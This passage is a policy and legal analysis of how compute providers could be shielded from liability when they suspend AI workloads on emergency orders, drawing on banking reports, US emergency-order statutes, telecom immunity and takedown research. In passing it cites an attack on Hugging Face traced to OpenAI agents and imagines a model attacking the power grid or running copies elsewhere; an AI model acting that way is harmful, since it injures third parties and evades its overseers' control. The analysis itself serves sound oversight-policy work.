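The European rule looks like the best fit for a compute provider that receives an official order. The order could identify an account and particular machines, and checking those details takes minutes. A provider that switched off the wrong customer's cluster because it skipped that check would have little claim to immunity. Courts should take the time available into account when judging negligence, and expect less care during an attack than in a routine freeze.

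### How often do banks act against harmless customers?

US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The share that leads to action is hard to establish, although Congress has asked for that information in a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code (2020). Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* describes the value of the reports to law enforcement as an unresolved question and predicts that AI agents will increase the number of filings.

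The available figures suggest that investigators directly use a small fraction of the reports. Five FBI programs, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational gangs, counted about 20,100 reports that named people they were investigating. That is about 0.4% of the year's total, though the count excludes hundreds of other agencies with access to the database. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had filed 640,000 reports in a year. Among those that kept track, law enforcement contacted the median bank about roughly 4% of its reports. The institute had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

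The reports are still useful to investigators. At the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service, 11.7% of the investigations opened in 2025 began with a filing under these rules, and nearly nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. A low rate of follow-up is acceptable when a mistaken report does the customer little harm, but mistaken suspensions would be expensive. If only one suspension in 25 were justified, there would be 24 mistaken one-day halts of the assumed cluster for each justified one, and those 24 would together cost about $384 million in rent and lost revenue.

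Regulators penalize missing reports much more heavily than unnecessary ones, which has encouraged banks to file when in doubt. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined a UBS brokerage $125 million. The government has recently tried to cut unnecessary reports, with guidance described in PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025). In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more by results, and JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can catch every illicit transaction.

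Many banks also go beyond reporting and drop whole groups of customers that might attract a regulator's attention, a practice known as de-risking. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks along the Mexican border for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80% of them had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and that the same share had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk. In Britain, banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures the Financial Conduct Authority released in 2023. Neither set of figures separates justified closures from overcautious ones.

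De-risking could happen in computing too. A cloud company facing large penalties for hosting a dangerous model might refuse small AI laboratories, or researchers who test models for harmful behavior, because the revenue from them would not justify the legal risk. It would be much less willing to refuse a developer that supplies a third of its revenue.

Sanctions lists produce a different kind of mistake, because many people share a name. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a case against a credit bureau that had compared only first and last names with OFAC's list. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after the bureau flagged him as a possible match. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people whose files had such alerts, and the bureau had sent 1,853 of those files to businesses over seven months. The bureau could have avoided many of these errors by also comparing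 birth dates.

Banks do better when they act on a specific complaint. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud ask banks at home and abroad to stop a stolen payment. Victims reported $362.6 million to it in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. The victim identifies the payment, so the bank does not have to guess which customer is dangerous. The nearest equivalent in computing would be for a hospital to trace an attack to a cloud company's internet addresses and ask the company to cut off the machines using them.

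### What would work for compute providers?

Banks can see who pays whom, how much and how often, and can compare this with a customer's past behavior. Bare-metal providers have no comparable view of a workload, so an equally broad duty to report suspicious activity would produce few useful reports unless the law limited it to signs they can see, such as attack traffic.

Lists of names would also work less well for AI workloads than for asset freezes. An official could list a developer, and providers would rarely mistake another company for it because there are so few frontier developers. But if someone else ran a copy of the same model under a different account, the provider would have no name to look for.

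Wrongly suspending an AI workload also harms different people than wrongly freezing a bank account. A delayed payment mainly hurts the payer and the recipient, but halting a model also hurts users who have no contract with the compute provider and may not know which one their AI service depends on. Nobody can recover the lost computing time, whereas a frozen balance keeps most of its value and may earn interest. Failing to act can also be worse, because investigators can sometimes recover laundered money but cannot undo an attack on a hospital. An AI suspension law therefore needs both faster decisions and better evidence than the banking rules require.

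Two less familiar parts of the banking system would be easier to copy. The first, under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, lets law enforcement agencies ask thousands of financial institutions at once, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive answers, about nine for each name. An agency with the same power over compute providers could quickly find every company renting chips to a developer. It could also send providers the internet addresses behind an attack and ask which provider owned the machines. That might have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

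The other protects banks that keep a suspicious account open at the request of investigators, who may want to see where the money goes. PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1960* explains that each request must include a termination date and that the bank must continue to file its usual reports. Officials might similarly want a provider to leave a misbehaving model running for an hour while they looked for its other copies, so they could stop them all together. A provider with a duty to suspend would need an exception for that hour. The banking rule protects the firm from regulators but does not expressly cover claims by third parties, and victims of an attack that continued during the delay would have good reason to sue.

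## How does US law protect firms that obey emergency orders?

Several US statutes protect companies that obey the government in an emergency, including the sanctions law and others written for manufacturers, power companies and telephone companies. The statutes differ in which claims they block, what a company must do to qualify, and whether it keeps its protection if a court later finds the order unlawful.

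### Defense orders to manufacturers

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defense work ahead of other work. A company that obeys may have to break its contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the act (*§ 4557* in the U.S. Code) therefore provides that no one is liable "for damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the act. The company keeps this protection even if a court later declares the order invalid, and it does not have to prove good faith.

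Suppose the government ordered a compute provider to give a defense project the 100,000 chips that a developer was renting. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act would block the developer's claim for lost income, even if a court later decided that the order was illegal. It is less clear that the Defense Production Act would authorize an order simply to switch the machines off, because its main purpose is to direct supplies toward national defense. The July FRONTIER Act would also rule out such an order against a frontier developer if the reason was imminent catastrophic risk.

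In 1952 Congress deleted the word "his" before "compliance". The older wording seemed to protect a company only for its own compliance, while the current wording arguably also covers a company that acts because someone else complied. This might protect a colocation provider that cut the power at the request of a tenant that had received the order.

Section 707 covers only damages and penalties. A customer could still ask a court to order the company to restore service, or refuse to pay for the days of service it lost. The section also gives the company no right to reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange tried to recover from the government what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits, and the Supreme Court held that section 707 provides immunity, not indemnity.

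### Emergency orders to power companies

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a company, without prior notice or a hearing, to generate or deliver electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Interconnection and coordination of facilities*, the companies involved first try to agree on payment. If they cannot, the government may set terms it finds just and reasonable.

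For decades the section did not say what should happen if an order conflicted with another law. According to a law firm's post on LexBlog, the owner of two power plants that had received such orders told regulators in 2011 that neither the Energy Department nor the environmental authorities would say that the orders overrode environmental law. The owner asked for a "solid legal basis to prevent the possibility of private citizen lawsuits". (The firm had represented clients in obtaining one of the orders.)

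Under the U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015), a company that has to break an environmental rule to comply with a 202(c) order is not treated as having violated it, and nobody can sue the company under that rule. This protection covers what the company did while the order was in effect, even if a court later sets the order aside. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the government can renew it.

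The protection also covers anything a company does to "voluntarily comply" with an order. If the FRONTIER Act had similar wording, a cloud provider could act on a section 8 order without first determining whether it was legally required to comply.

Section 202(c) does not protect firms from contract claims, however. If a power company had hired a firm to demolish its plant and was then ordered to keep the plant running, it would have to defend any claim by the firm under ordinary contract law. For a compute provider, contract claims are the main risk, and environmental law is probably a minor one.

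The Energy Department recently issued Order No. 202-26-26 to the Orlando Utilities Commission about its Stanton Energy Center. The numbering suggests that this was the department's 26th such order of 2026. The *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, filed by outside groups called the Public Interest Organizations, asks the department to reconsider the order and put it on hold. The utility, which has to obey the order, is protected from environmental claims and can seek payment. A 2025 commentary in the National Law Review defended the department's earlier orders, saying they addressed local problems that could cause blackouts, even if they might look ideological.

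Section 215A of the same act, added in 2015 and codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 824o–1*, applies once the president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing. The emergency can be a physical attack, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm, either under way or imminent. The Energy Secretary may then order whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding from the president.

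A company does not violate the Federal Power Act or the grid's reliability standards by obeying a 215A order, and it gets the same protection from environmental liability that a 202(c) order provides. It can lose both protections if it acts with gross negligence. Regulators must let it recover substantial costs that it prudently incurred and cannot reasonably recover through its normal prices. If it acts to protect the power supply of a designated military site, the site pays the full extra cost. Officials must also try to give key employees temporary access to the relevant classified information.

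This section may already allow a kind of AI suspension. An order can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a large data center that draws its power from the transmission grid is arguably a user. If a model running there were attacking the grid, the president could declare an emergency and the Secretary could order the data center's operator to disconnect the machines. The operator might object that the attack was not a "malicious act" if no person intended it. The operator would have no express protection against claims by the customer whose model it had disconnected.

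### Telephone companies and the NSA

In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) eavesdrop without warrants, and that telecommunications companies had helped. Bush later confirmed that he had authorized a surveillance program in the weeks after September 11, 2001, and said it covered only international communications. Tash Hepting and other customers sued AT&T, alleging that the company had given the NSA direct access to its domestic network. Customers of Verizon, Sprint, BellSouth and other companies filed similar lawsuits, and in August 2006 most of the cases were transferred to a single federal court in San Francisco.

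Older statutes gave the companies immunity if they had acted on a valid court order or a written certification from the government. But the government treated whether any particular company had helped as a state secret, so a company that had such an order or certification could not show it to the judge. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case against AT&T.

Congress intervened in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. The Senate Intelligence Committee feared that without immunity companies "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011). The committee also expected the lawsuits to drag on even if they eventually failed.

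The new immunity was retroactive, so it covered lawsuits that customers had already filed. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, a court must dismiss a lawsuit over help to an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that one of five things is true:

- the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance ordered the help;
- the government obtained it through a written certification under existing law;
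- the government obtained it through a directive under the surveillance statutes;
- the help was part of a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, and a senior official had told the company in writing that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful";
- the company did not provide the alleged help.

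The fourth ground requires only that a senior official said in writing that the program was legal, so the court does not have to decide whether it was. The judge must accept the attorney general's certification unless it lacks "substantial evidence", a lenient standard. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the certification in private and may not reveal which of the five grounds it relied on. A customer could therefore lose the case without finding out whether the company had obeyed a court order, relied on an official's letter or done nothing.

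Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certification and a classified one. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, although he described the provision as unlike any other immunity law. Customers in 33 of the lawsuits appealed. EFF's *Hepting petition for certiorari*, their later request for Supreme Court review, argued that Congress had let the attorney general choose between two incompatible legal standards for lawsuits already under way.

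The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in December 2011. It reasoned that officials often have the power to trigger a legal defense for someone else, and that here Congress had listed the permitted grounds and given judges a role in checking them. The court also held that the act did not deny customers access to the courts, because they could still sue the government over the same surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012, almost seven years after the first news reports.

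A cloud company that complied with an informal request to suspend an AI workload today would have to hope for a similar rescue. It probably could not use the 2008 immunity, even though its definitions cover remote computing services and, since a 2024 amendment, many other companies with access to communications equipment. Its first three grounds concern surveillance, and the fourth covers a program authorized no later than January 2007.

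The table compares the four protections.

| Statute | What it blocks | Main condition | If the order proves unlawful | Does it block a customer's contract claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Damages and penalties | The act results from compliance with a rule, regulation or order | Protection continues | Yes, for damages |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Liability under environmental law | The act was necessary to comply | Protection continues | No |
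| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Liability under the Federal Power Act and environmental law | The act was necessary to comply, without gross negligence | Environmental protection continues; the rest is unclear | Not expressly |
| Telecom immunity of 2008 | Civil lawsuits over help to intelligence agencies | The attorney general certifies one of five grounds | Protection continues if officials had told the company in writing that the program was lawful | Yes |

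### Where the protection stops

None of these statutes offers a good model for protecting a provider that acts before an order arrives, because there is no order to comply with yet. Suppose a provider sees attack traffic at 2 p.m. and stops the assumed cluster, and the order reaches it at 8 p.m. The six unprotected hours would cost the customer $1.5 million in rent and about $2.5 million in revenue. A legislature that wants providers to act first would need to add the short hold discussed earlier, or extend the immunity back to the start of the suspension once an official confirms the suspension.

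A company can also go further than its order. Suppose officials order a provider to stop 10,000 of a customer's 100,000 chips, and the provider stops them all because it cannot separate them in time. The other 90,000 cost $5.4 million a day. Under wording like section 202(c), the provider would have to prove that stopping those chips was "necessary" to comply. Section 707's wording, "directly or indirectly", is broader, but it would probably not protect a provider that left the whole cluster off for a week after the order expired.

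Courts have treated informal requests inconsistently. In *Lopez*, the Eleventh Circuit held that agents' verbal instructions did not protect the bank by themselves. The telecom statute's fourth ground requires a written request or directive from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or that person's deputy. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), however, the Fifth Circuit accepted that informal government pressure could excuse a delay, since the government could issue formal orders if the company refused. The manufacturer had delivered airliners late, partly because the government had pressed it to put military work for the Vietnam War first. Eastern had won about $24.5 million over the delays, but the appeals court overturned the verdict.

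The manufacturer's contract also had a clause that excused delays caused by government priorities. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has no such clause covering informal requests. A provider with a contract like that could reduce its risk by asking the official to put the request in writing and cite the law that authorizes it, though it might not have time to do so.

A federal immunity must also override state law, which governs most commercial contracts in the United States. Section 707 does this with the broad phrase "No person shall be held liable". The telecom statute is more explicit. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", covers lawsuits in federal and state courts, and lets a company move a state lawsuit to federal court. It also bars states from investigating or penalizing companies for the help they gave.

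The July FRONTIER Act has no comparable wording for contract claims against compute providers. A court would probably let a section 8 order override the contract only if the order clearly bound the provider.

Even a well-drafted immunity clause might not block every claim. Large commercial contracts often send disputes to private arbitrators, and a clause that bars lawsuits "in any court", as part of the sanctions law does, may leave room to argue that it does not cover arbitration. Congress could address this by naming arbitration in the clause. A foreign court might not apply an American immunity at all, so a provider with customers abroad would still need to cover foreign claims in its contracts.

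### Who would challenge an unlawful order?

Civil liberties groups raised the serious objection that telecom immunity leaves a phone company little reason to refuse an illegal request. Surveillance is secret, so the company may be the only party outside the government that knows about the request. Fear of liability does seem to matter to some companies. According to a lawyer for its former chief executive, the phone company Qwest turned down a request for customers' call records after September 11 because it came without a warrant or other legal process.

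The Ninth Circuit answered that customers could sue the government. Hepting and others were already doing so in a separate case, *Jewel v. NSA*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, Judge Walker dismissed that case in January 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. Lawfare reported that the Ninth Circuit revived the suit the same day it upheld the companies' immunity.

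But the courts never ruled in this case on whether the surveillance was legal. The district court ruled for the government in 2019, largely because the customers could not prove their claims without secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2022. The customers had already lost their claims against the companies on the ground that they could sue the government.

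A developer whose workload is stopped can challenge the order much more easily than a phone customer who may never know that anyone listened in. The developer notices at once, can measure its losses, and can afford lawyers. It is also better placed to bring a challenge than the provider, which knows little about the model and may want to stay on good terms with officials. Giving the provider immunity therefore does less harm than it did in the telecom cases, as long as the developer can get a prompt hearing.

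Neither July bill fully provides for prompt review of an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, and the department would have up to 30 days to decide. At $6 million a day, a 30-day wait would cost $180 million in rent. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems no court could decide whether the Secretary had met the bill's requirements.

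H.R. 9917 would let the company that received an order ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A developer could therefore challenge an order addressed to it. But if the Secretary ordered Amazon to stop running Claude on Bedrock, the bill would give the right to appeal to Amazon, not to Anthropic, which develops Claude. Because Amazon would be immune from liability for obeying, it might decide that an appeal was not worth the trouble, especially if it could sell other models to the same customers.

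The provider may still have a financial reason to object if its contract cancels the rent during a suspension, as OpenAI's contracts usually do, but not if it can keep billing the customer. A suspension law should therefore give the developer its own right to challenge any order that stops its workload, whoever received the order. Hospitals and other customers that depend on the model for essential services may also need a way to ask for an exemption.

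### What an immunity clause would need

Congress could combine parts of the existing statutes. In plain words, a clause for compute providers might contain these rules:

1. A provider is not liable for suspending or restricting a workload to carry out an emergency order, even if the order names only the developer.
2. The suspension is not a breach of contract, and no court or arbitrator may award damages for it or require the provider to restore service while the order is in force. This rule overrides state law and any contract term.
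3. The order must be in writing, come from an official with authority to issue it, and identify the account or machines to stop. A spoken order counts for a few hours, until the written version arrives.
4. The provider must confirm through an official channel that the order is genuine, but does not have to check the evidence behind it.
5. The protection continues if a court later finds the order unlawful. It ends when the provider learns that the order is no longer in force and has had a reasonable time to restart the machines.
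6. The protection extends to other workloads that the provider could not reasonably separate in the time available.
7. A provider loses the protection if it carelessly stops the wrong customer, causes other damage through gross negligence, or deliberately uses the order to harm a competitor.
8. The provider may show the order to the customer and to a court. If officials need to keep part of it secret, they must certify to the court that they issued it.
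9. The customer may challenge the order in court promptly, and keeps any claim it has against the government.

The first rule is based on the "voluntarily comply" wording in the Federal Power Act, the second adapts the sanctions law's discharge clause, and the fifth follows section 707. Without the fifth rule, a provider would have to predict a court's ruling before deciding whether to obey, and a cautious provider might leave a dangerous workload running while its lawyers studied the order.

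The requirement to confirm the order protects customers from impostors. Without it, a criminal or a rival could shut down a frontier developer by emailing a forged order. Providers and the responsible agency would need to exchange contact details and test the channel in advance, as NC12 would have required in Britain.

The standard of care is harder to choose. The seventh rule applies the EU sanctions regulation's ordinary negligence standard to mistakes about whom to suspend. It applies section 215A's more lenient gross negligence standard to how the provider stops the machines, because officials may want them off before the customer can save its work.

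The phone companies could not use their existing immunity because the proof was secret. The eighth rule addresses this problem and, unlike the telecom statute, would not let the government hide the legal basis for the protection. If officials want a provider to rely on an order, they should at least have to acknowledge the order in court.

Under these rules, CoreWeave could suspend OpenAI's workload in response to a section 8 order without first deciding whether the order bound CoreWeave or fit an exception in the contract. OpenAI could go straight to court against the government. The clause would not protect CoreWeave if it acted before an official issued an order.

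## Do firms cut off too much when the law penalises only inaction?

A provider that suspends a workload before any order arrives must rely on a complaint or its own suspicion. Companies that host other people's websites, videos and posts have been in that position since the 1990s. Many face a penalty for ignoring a valid complaint but lose almost nothing by obeying a false one, and researchers have tested how they respond. Their experience is the best available guide to whether a suspension duty would cause over-suspension, which means suspending harmless workloads, or suspending any workload more widely or for longer than the danger requires.

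### How notice-and-takedown works

Under notice-and-takedown, a host is not liable for unlawful material that its customers upload, as long as it removes the material quickly after a complaint. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 sets out the best-known version:

1. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the allegedly infringing copy.
2. The host removes the copy promptly and tells the customer.
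3. The customer may dispute the claim by sending a counter-notice, which the host forwards to the owner.
4. If the owner does not sue, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice.

A host that ignores a valid notice can lose this protection, and a court may then award the owner up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Removing lawful material carries very little risk, because the statute shields the host from the customer's claims if it follows the required steps, and its terms of service usually exclude those claims too. This is close to the case of a duty with full immunity in the incentive model used earlier, where a company acts on the slightest suspicion.

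### How many complaints are wrong?

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from the 108 million that a public archive collected over six months in 2013. Almost all of them asked Google to drop a link from its search results, and automated systems appeared to have sent every one in the sample. The researchers and a team of law students checked each request by hand and found that in 4.2% of cases, the material plainly did not match the work it had supposedly copied. For instance, one complaint about the singer Usher's recordings targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. In total, 28.4% of the requests raised some doubt about their validity. Most of these failed to identify the work or the copy properly, or concerned copying that might have been fair use, which US law permits.

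A questionable request does not necessarily lead to a wrongful removal. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, and a badly written notice can still identify a pirated film. But the researchers assumed that a request was valid if the material had already disappeared, so they probably missed some bad ones. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that notices sent mostly to Google cannot represent all notices. Google helped pay for the research but did not see the results before publication.

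A second sample, of 1,732 requests about Google's image search, is better evidence of how a company handles bad complaints. About 70% were questionable, largely because one person had sent more than half of the requests and all of hers were probably invalid. Fiala and Husovec (2022) noted in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* that Google nevertheless removed 58.8% of the links. Even if Google granted every request that raised no doubts, it must have removed roughly 29% of the links in response to questionable ones.

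The researchers also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and complainants. Most hosts admitted to removing material when they were unsure, and four granted every request. One host that did review doubtful complaints described each refusal as "betting the company". But some hosts that depended on loyal users pushed back and asked complainants to withdraw weak claims. The hosts had an interest in emphasizing their fear of liability, but their account fits what Google did with the image requests.

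### What happens when the complaint is fake?

Researchers can test whether providers remove lawful material by posting some themselves and then complaining about it. Ahlert (2004) described one such test in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*. He and two colleagues at Oxford posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with one British and one American provider, then complained on behalf of a fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider removed the page almost immediately, while the American one asked detailed questions.

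Dutch digital rights campaigners repeated the test with ten providers. Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, reported that seven removed an 1871 text by a famous Dutch author, even though it had a public-domain notice at the bottom. The complaint came from a free Hotmail account. One provider took the page down within three hours, and another sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Only one of the ten clearly looked at the page and noticed that the copyright had expired. Of the other two that left the text up, one distrusted the Hotmail address and the other never dealt with the complaint.

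The Oxford researchers had doubts about their own result, according to Nas. The American provider had asked for a declaration of good faith, which the researchers would not make falsely. A less scrupulous complainant would have signed, and the provider might then have removed the page without reading it. Two of the Dutch providers used a detailed questionnaire but accepted a fake address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, then ordered the customer to take the page down, which suggests that a form does little to stop people who are willing to lie.

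Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven search engines and hosts for *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011), a study for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore. Indian rules at the time gave companies 36 hours to act and did not require them to notify the person whose material they removed. Six of the seven removed too much. A news site deleted a reader's comment about student protests, along with Dara's own reply that students should not resort to violence. The seventh company refused to stop displaying a diaper after Dara complained that prolonged wetness could harm minors. Its lawyers called the complaint frivolous and threatened to sue.

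These tests show that some companies act on baseless complaints without checking them, but not how often this happens. The tests are all more than a decade old and covered 19 companies, which the researchers did not choose at random. Nas's fictional customer also never answered the provider's messages, whereas real customers who cared about their page presumably would have.

India's Supreme Court changed the rule in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. A former Google lawyer explained for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that courts and public authorities would now decide what was illegal, while platforms could still enforce their own terms. Under a similar rule, a private complaint would not oblige a compute provider to suspend a workload, but the provider would still face pressure to obey weak demands from officials. An Indian high court has since rejected a challenge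 by the social network X to the government's system for ordering removals. Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* argues that the threat of losing immunity still pushes companies to remove too much.

### Germany's fines for systematic failure

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) seemed likely to cause over-removal on a much larger scale. From January 2018 it required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts, such as criminal threats and incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. A company that systematically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million, but the law set no penalty for removing a lawful post.

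The platforms still rejected most complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items that users reported under the law, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, who studied these figures for the Brussels research institute CEPS, concluded that the law had not led platforms to remove content first and review it later. Martin Eifert, a law professor who evaluated the law for the German justice ministry in 2020, also found no clear sign that platforms were systematically removing too much.

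Even with a low removal rate, the platforms may have removed lawful posts, because they also checked reported posts against their own worldwide rules, which prohibit a good deal of lawful speech. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research center at Vanderbilt University, had lawyers assess comments that had disappeared from German Facebook pages and YouTube channels, and they judged more than 98% lawful. That figure is weak evidence about NetzDG's effect, however, because the people who ran the pages could have deleted the comments themselves, and some of the lawful comments may have been removed as spam.

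The German results weaken the claim that a large one-sided penalty always produces indiscriminate removal. One reason for these results is probably that the fine applied to systematic failure, so a platform could make an honest mistake about a single post without risking €50 million. The platforms also employed many reviewers and earned money from keeping users active.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

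The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is closer to the design that critics of NetzDG feared. It gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent, including an AI-generated one, and known identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, and the rule covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' own material. It would generally not cover a company that only rents out computers.

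The act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but a platform that ignored 1,000 valid removal requests could owe about $53 million. The act has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for a false request.

Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, so there is little experience to go on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule, sent its first warnings to 12 companies with AI image tools. The companies appeared to have no proper way for victims to request removal, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. No one appears to have published figures on wrongful removals under the act, and the government may not collect them. The FTC's complaints website is for reporting platforms that failed to remove an image or set up a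 removal process (FTC, 2026), so the agency will hear mainly about those failures rather than about wrongful removals.

A rule that penalises only inaction may be defensible even without good data. Victims suffer serious harm while an intimate image spreads, and removing a lawful image by mistake usually does much less harm. Supporters of a suspension duty would make the same argument about dangerous AI workloads.

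### Why customers rarely fight back

A right to object could correct many mistakes, but in the US people rarely send counter-notices. Only one of the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of complaints a year. Fiala and Husovec report that counter-notices are usually sent for less than 1% of removed material, well below the share of complaints with obvious defects.

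Customers have several reasons not to object to a removal. Those who do must give the complainant their name and address, and they risk a lawsuit with damages of up to $150,000 per work. Most know little about copyright and cannot judge that risk. Even a customer who wins usually waits at least ten business days for the material to be restored, while some large platforms grant the original removal request within minutes. Stanford CIS's *Counter-Notice Does Not Fix Over-Removal of Online Speech* (2017) criticized the European Commission for assuming that this kind of procedure would make up for mistaken removals.

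Complainants risk much less. Section 512(f) lets the victim of a false notice sue, but only if the complainant knowingly misrepresented something important. A sincere belief protects the complainant even if it is unreasonable, and sincerity is hard to disprove. A victim who wins can recover only proven losses and legal costs, and the loss from a missing web page is often too small to justify a lawsuit. Victims occasionally succeed, as in 2004, when a federal court in California held the voting machine maker Diebold liable for using copyright notices to suppress embarrassing internal emails.

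A dishonest complainant may also be impossible to find. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes how someone copied the organisation's article criticising a public relations firm onto a fake website, then told Google that the original was the copy. The complaints in that campaign were made under the names of companies that did not exist. A penalty could deter such a complainant only if the host first checked who was complaining.

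### Do cheap appeals and fees help?

The European Union tried to make objecting easier with the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024. A host must give the affected customer reasons when it removes material or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. Larger online platforms must also accept free internal appeals for at least six months, with staff supervising the decisions. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but the ruling does not bind the platform. Platforms must also temporarily ignore complaints from people who frequently send obviously baseless ones.

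Users have used these appeals far more than Americans have used counter-notices. According to the European Commission, users challenged more than 165 million moderation decisions in about two years, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them, or about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

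People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so neither percentage is an overall error rate. Most of the original decisions enforced the platforms' own rules, so the figures do not isolate the effect of legal penalties. But given 50 million reversals, it seems unlikely that users who did not object had generally deserved the decision.

A developer would get only part of this protection from a European cloud provider. The *Code of Conduct for Notice-and-Take-Down 2026* (2026), from the Dutch industry body NBIP, notes that the Digital Services Act's rules on handling complaints cover cloud and hosting companies. But the right to appeal applies only to platforms that spread users' material to the public. Even the duty to give reasons may not apply if a model is dangerous because of what it does, since the act mainly concerns illegal information that customers store or publish.

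The outside bodies resemble an idea that Fiala and Husovec tested on 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) explains that the idea is to give a platform a reason to invest in finding its mistakes by charging it a small fee for each wrongful removal.

In the experiment, one student played the host and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. "Yes" stood for removing the material and "no" for keeping it. Each wrong "no" added ten percentage points to the host's risk of losing all earnings from a set of five rounds, while a wrong "yes" cost the host nothing directly. A second student played the customer, who lost money whenever the host chose removal. The customer could pay to complain to the host, but the host had to reconsider only a quarter of the time. Some pairs also had an outside reviewer,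 who charged the customer a fee. If the customer won, the host had to refund the fee and pay extra.

| Result in the last 15 rounds | Complaint to host only | Outside review available |
|---|---|---|
| Host's first decision wrongly removes | 30% | 19% |
| Host's first decision wrongly keeps | 12% | 18% |
| Customer objects to a removal | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcome is correct | 58% | 75% |

Outside review made final outcomes more accurate, mainly because customers used it. The hosts' first decisions did not improve significantly overall, though they did on the easier mazes. The experiment assumed that the reviewer never made a mistake, which no real body can match. Customers had no reason to object when a host wrongly kept material, so those errors nearly always remained.

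Out of every 100 decisions, outside review cut the final wrongful removals from about 30 to 7 but increased the wrongful keeps from about 12 to 18. The increase in the hosts' wrongful keeps fell just short of statistical significance. At these rates, outside review reduces total harm only if a wrongful keep does less than about four times the harm of a wrongful removal. In the earlier example, a dangerous workload did $1 billion of damage and a mistaken three-day halt cost $30 million, so the ratio was about 33. A fee large enough to make compute providers hesitate could therefore do more harm than good. Fiala and Husovec recommended calibrating the penalties carefully.

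### How well does the comparison fit compute providers?

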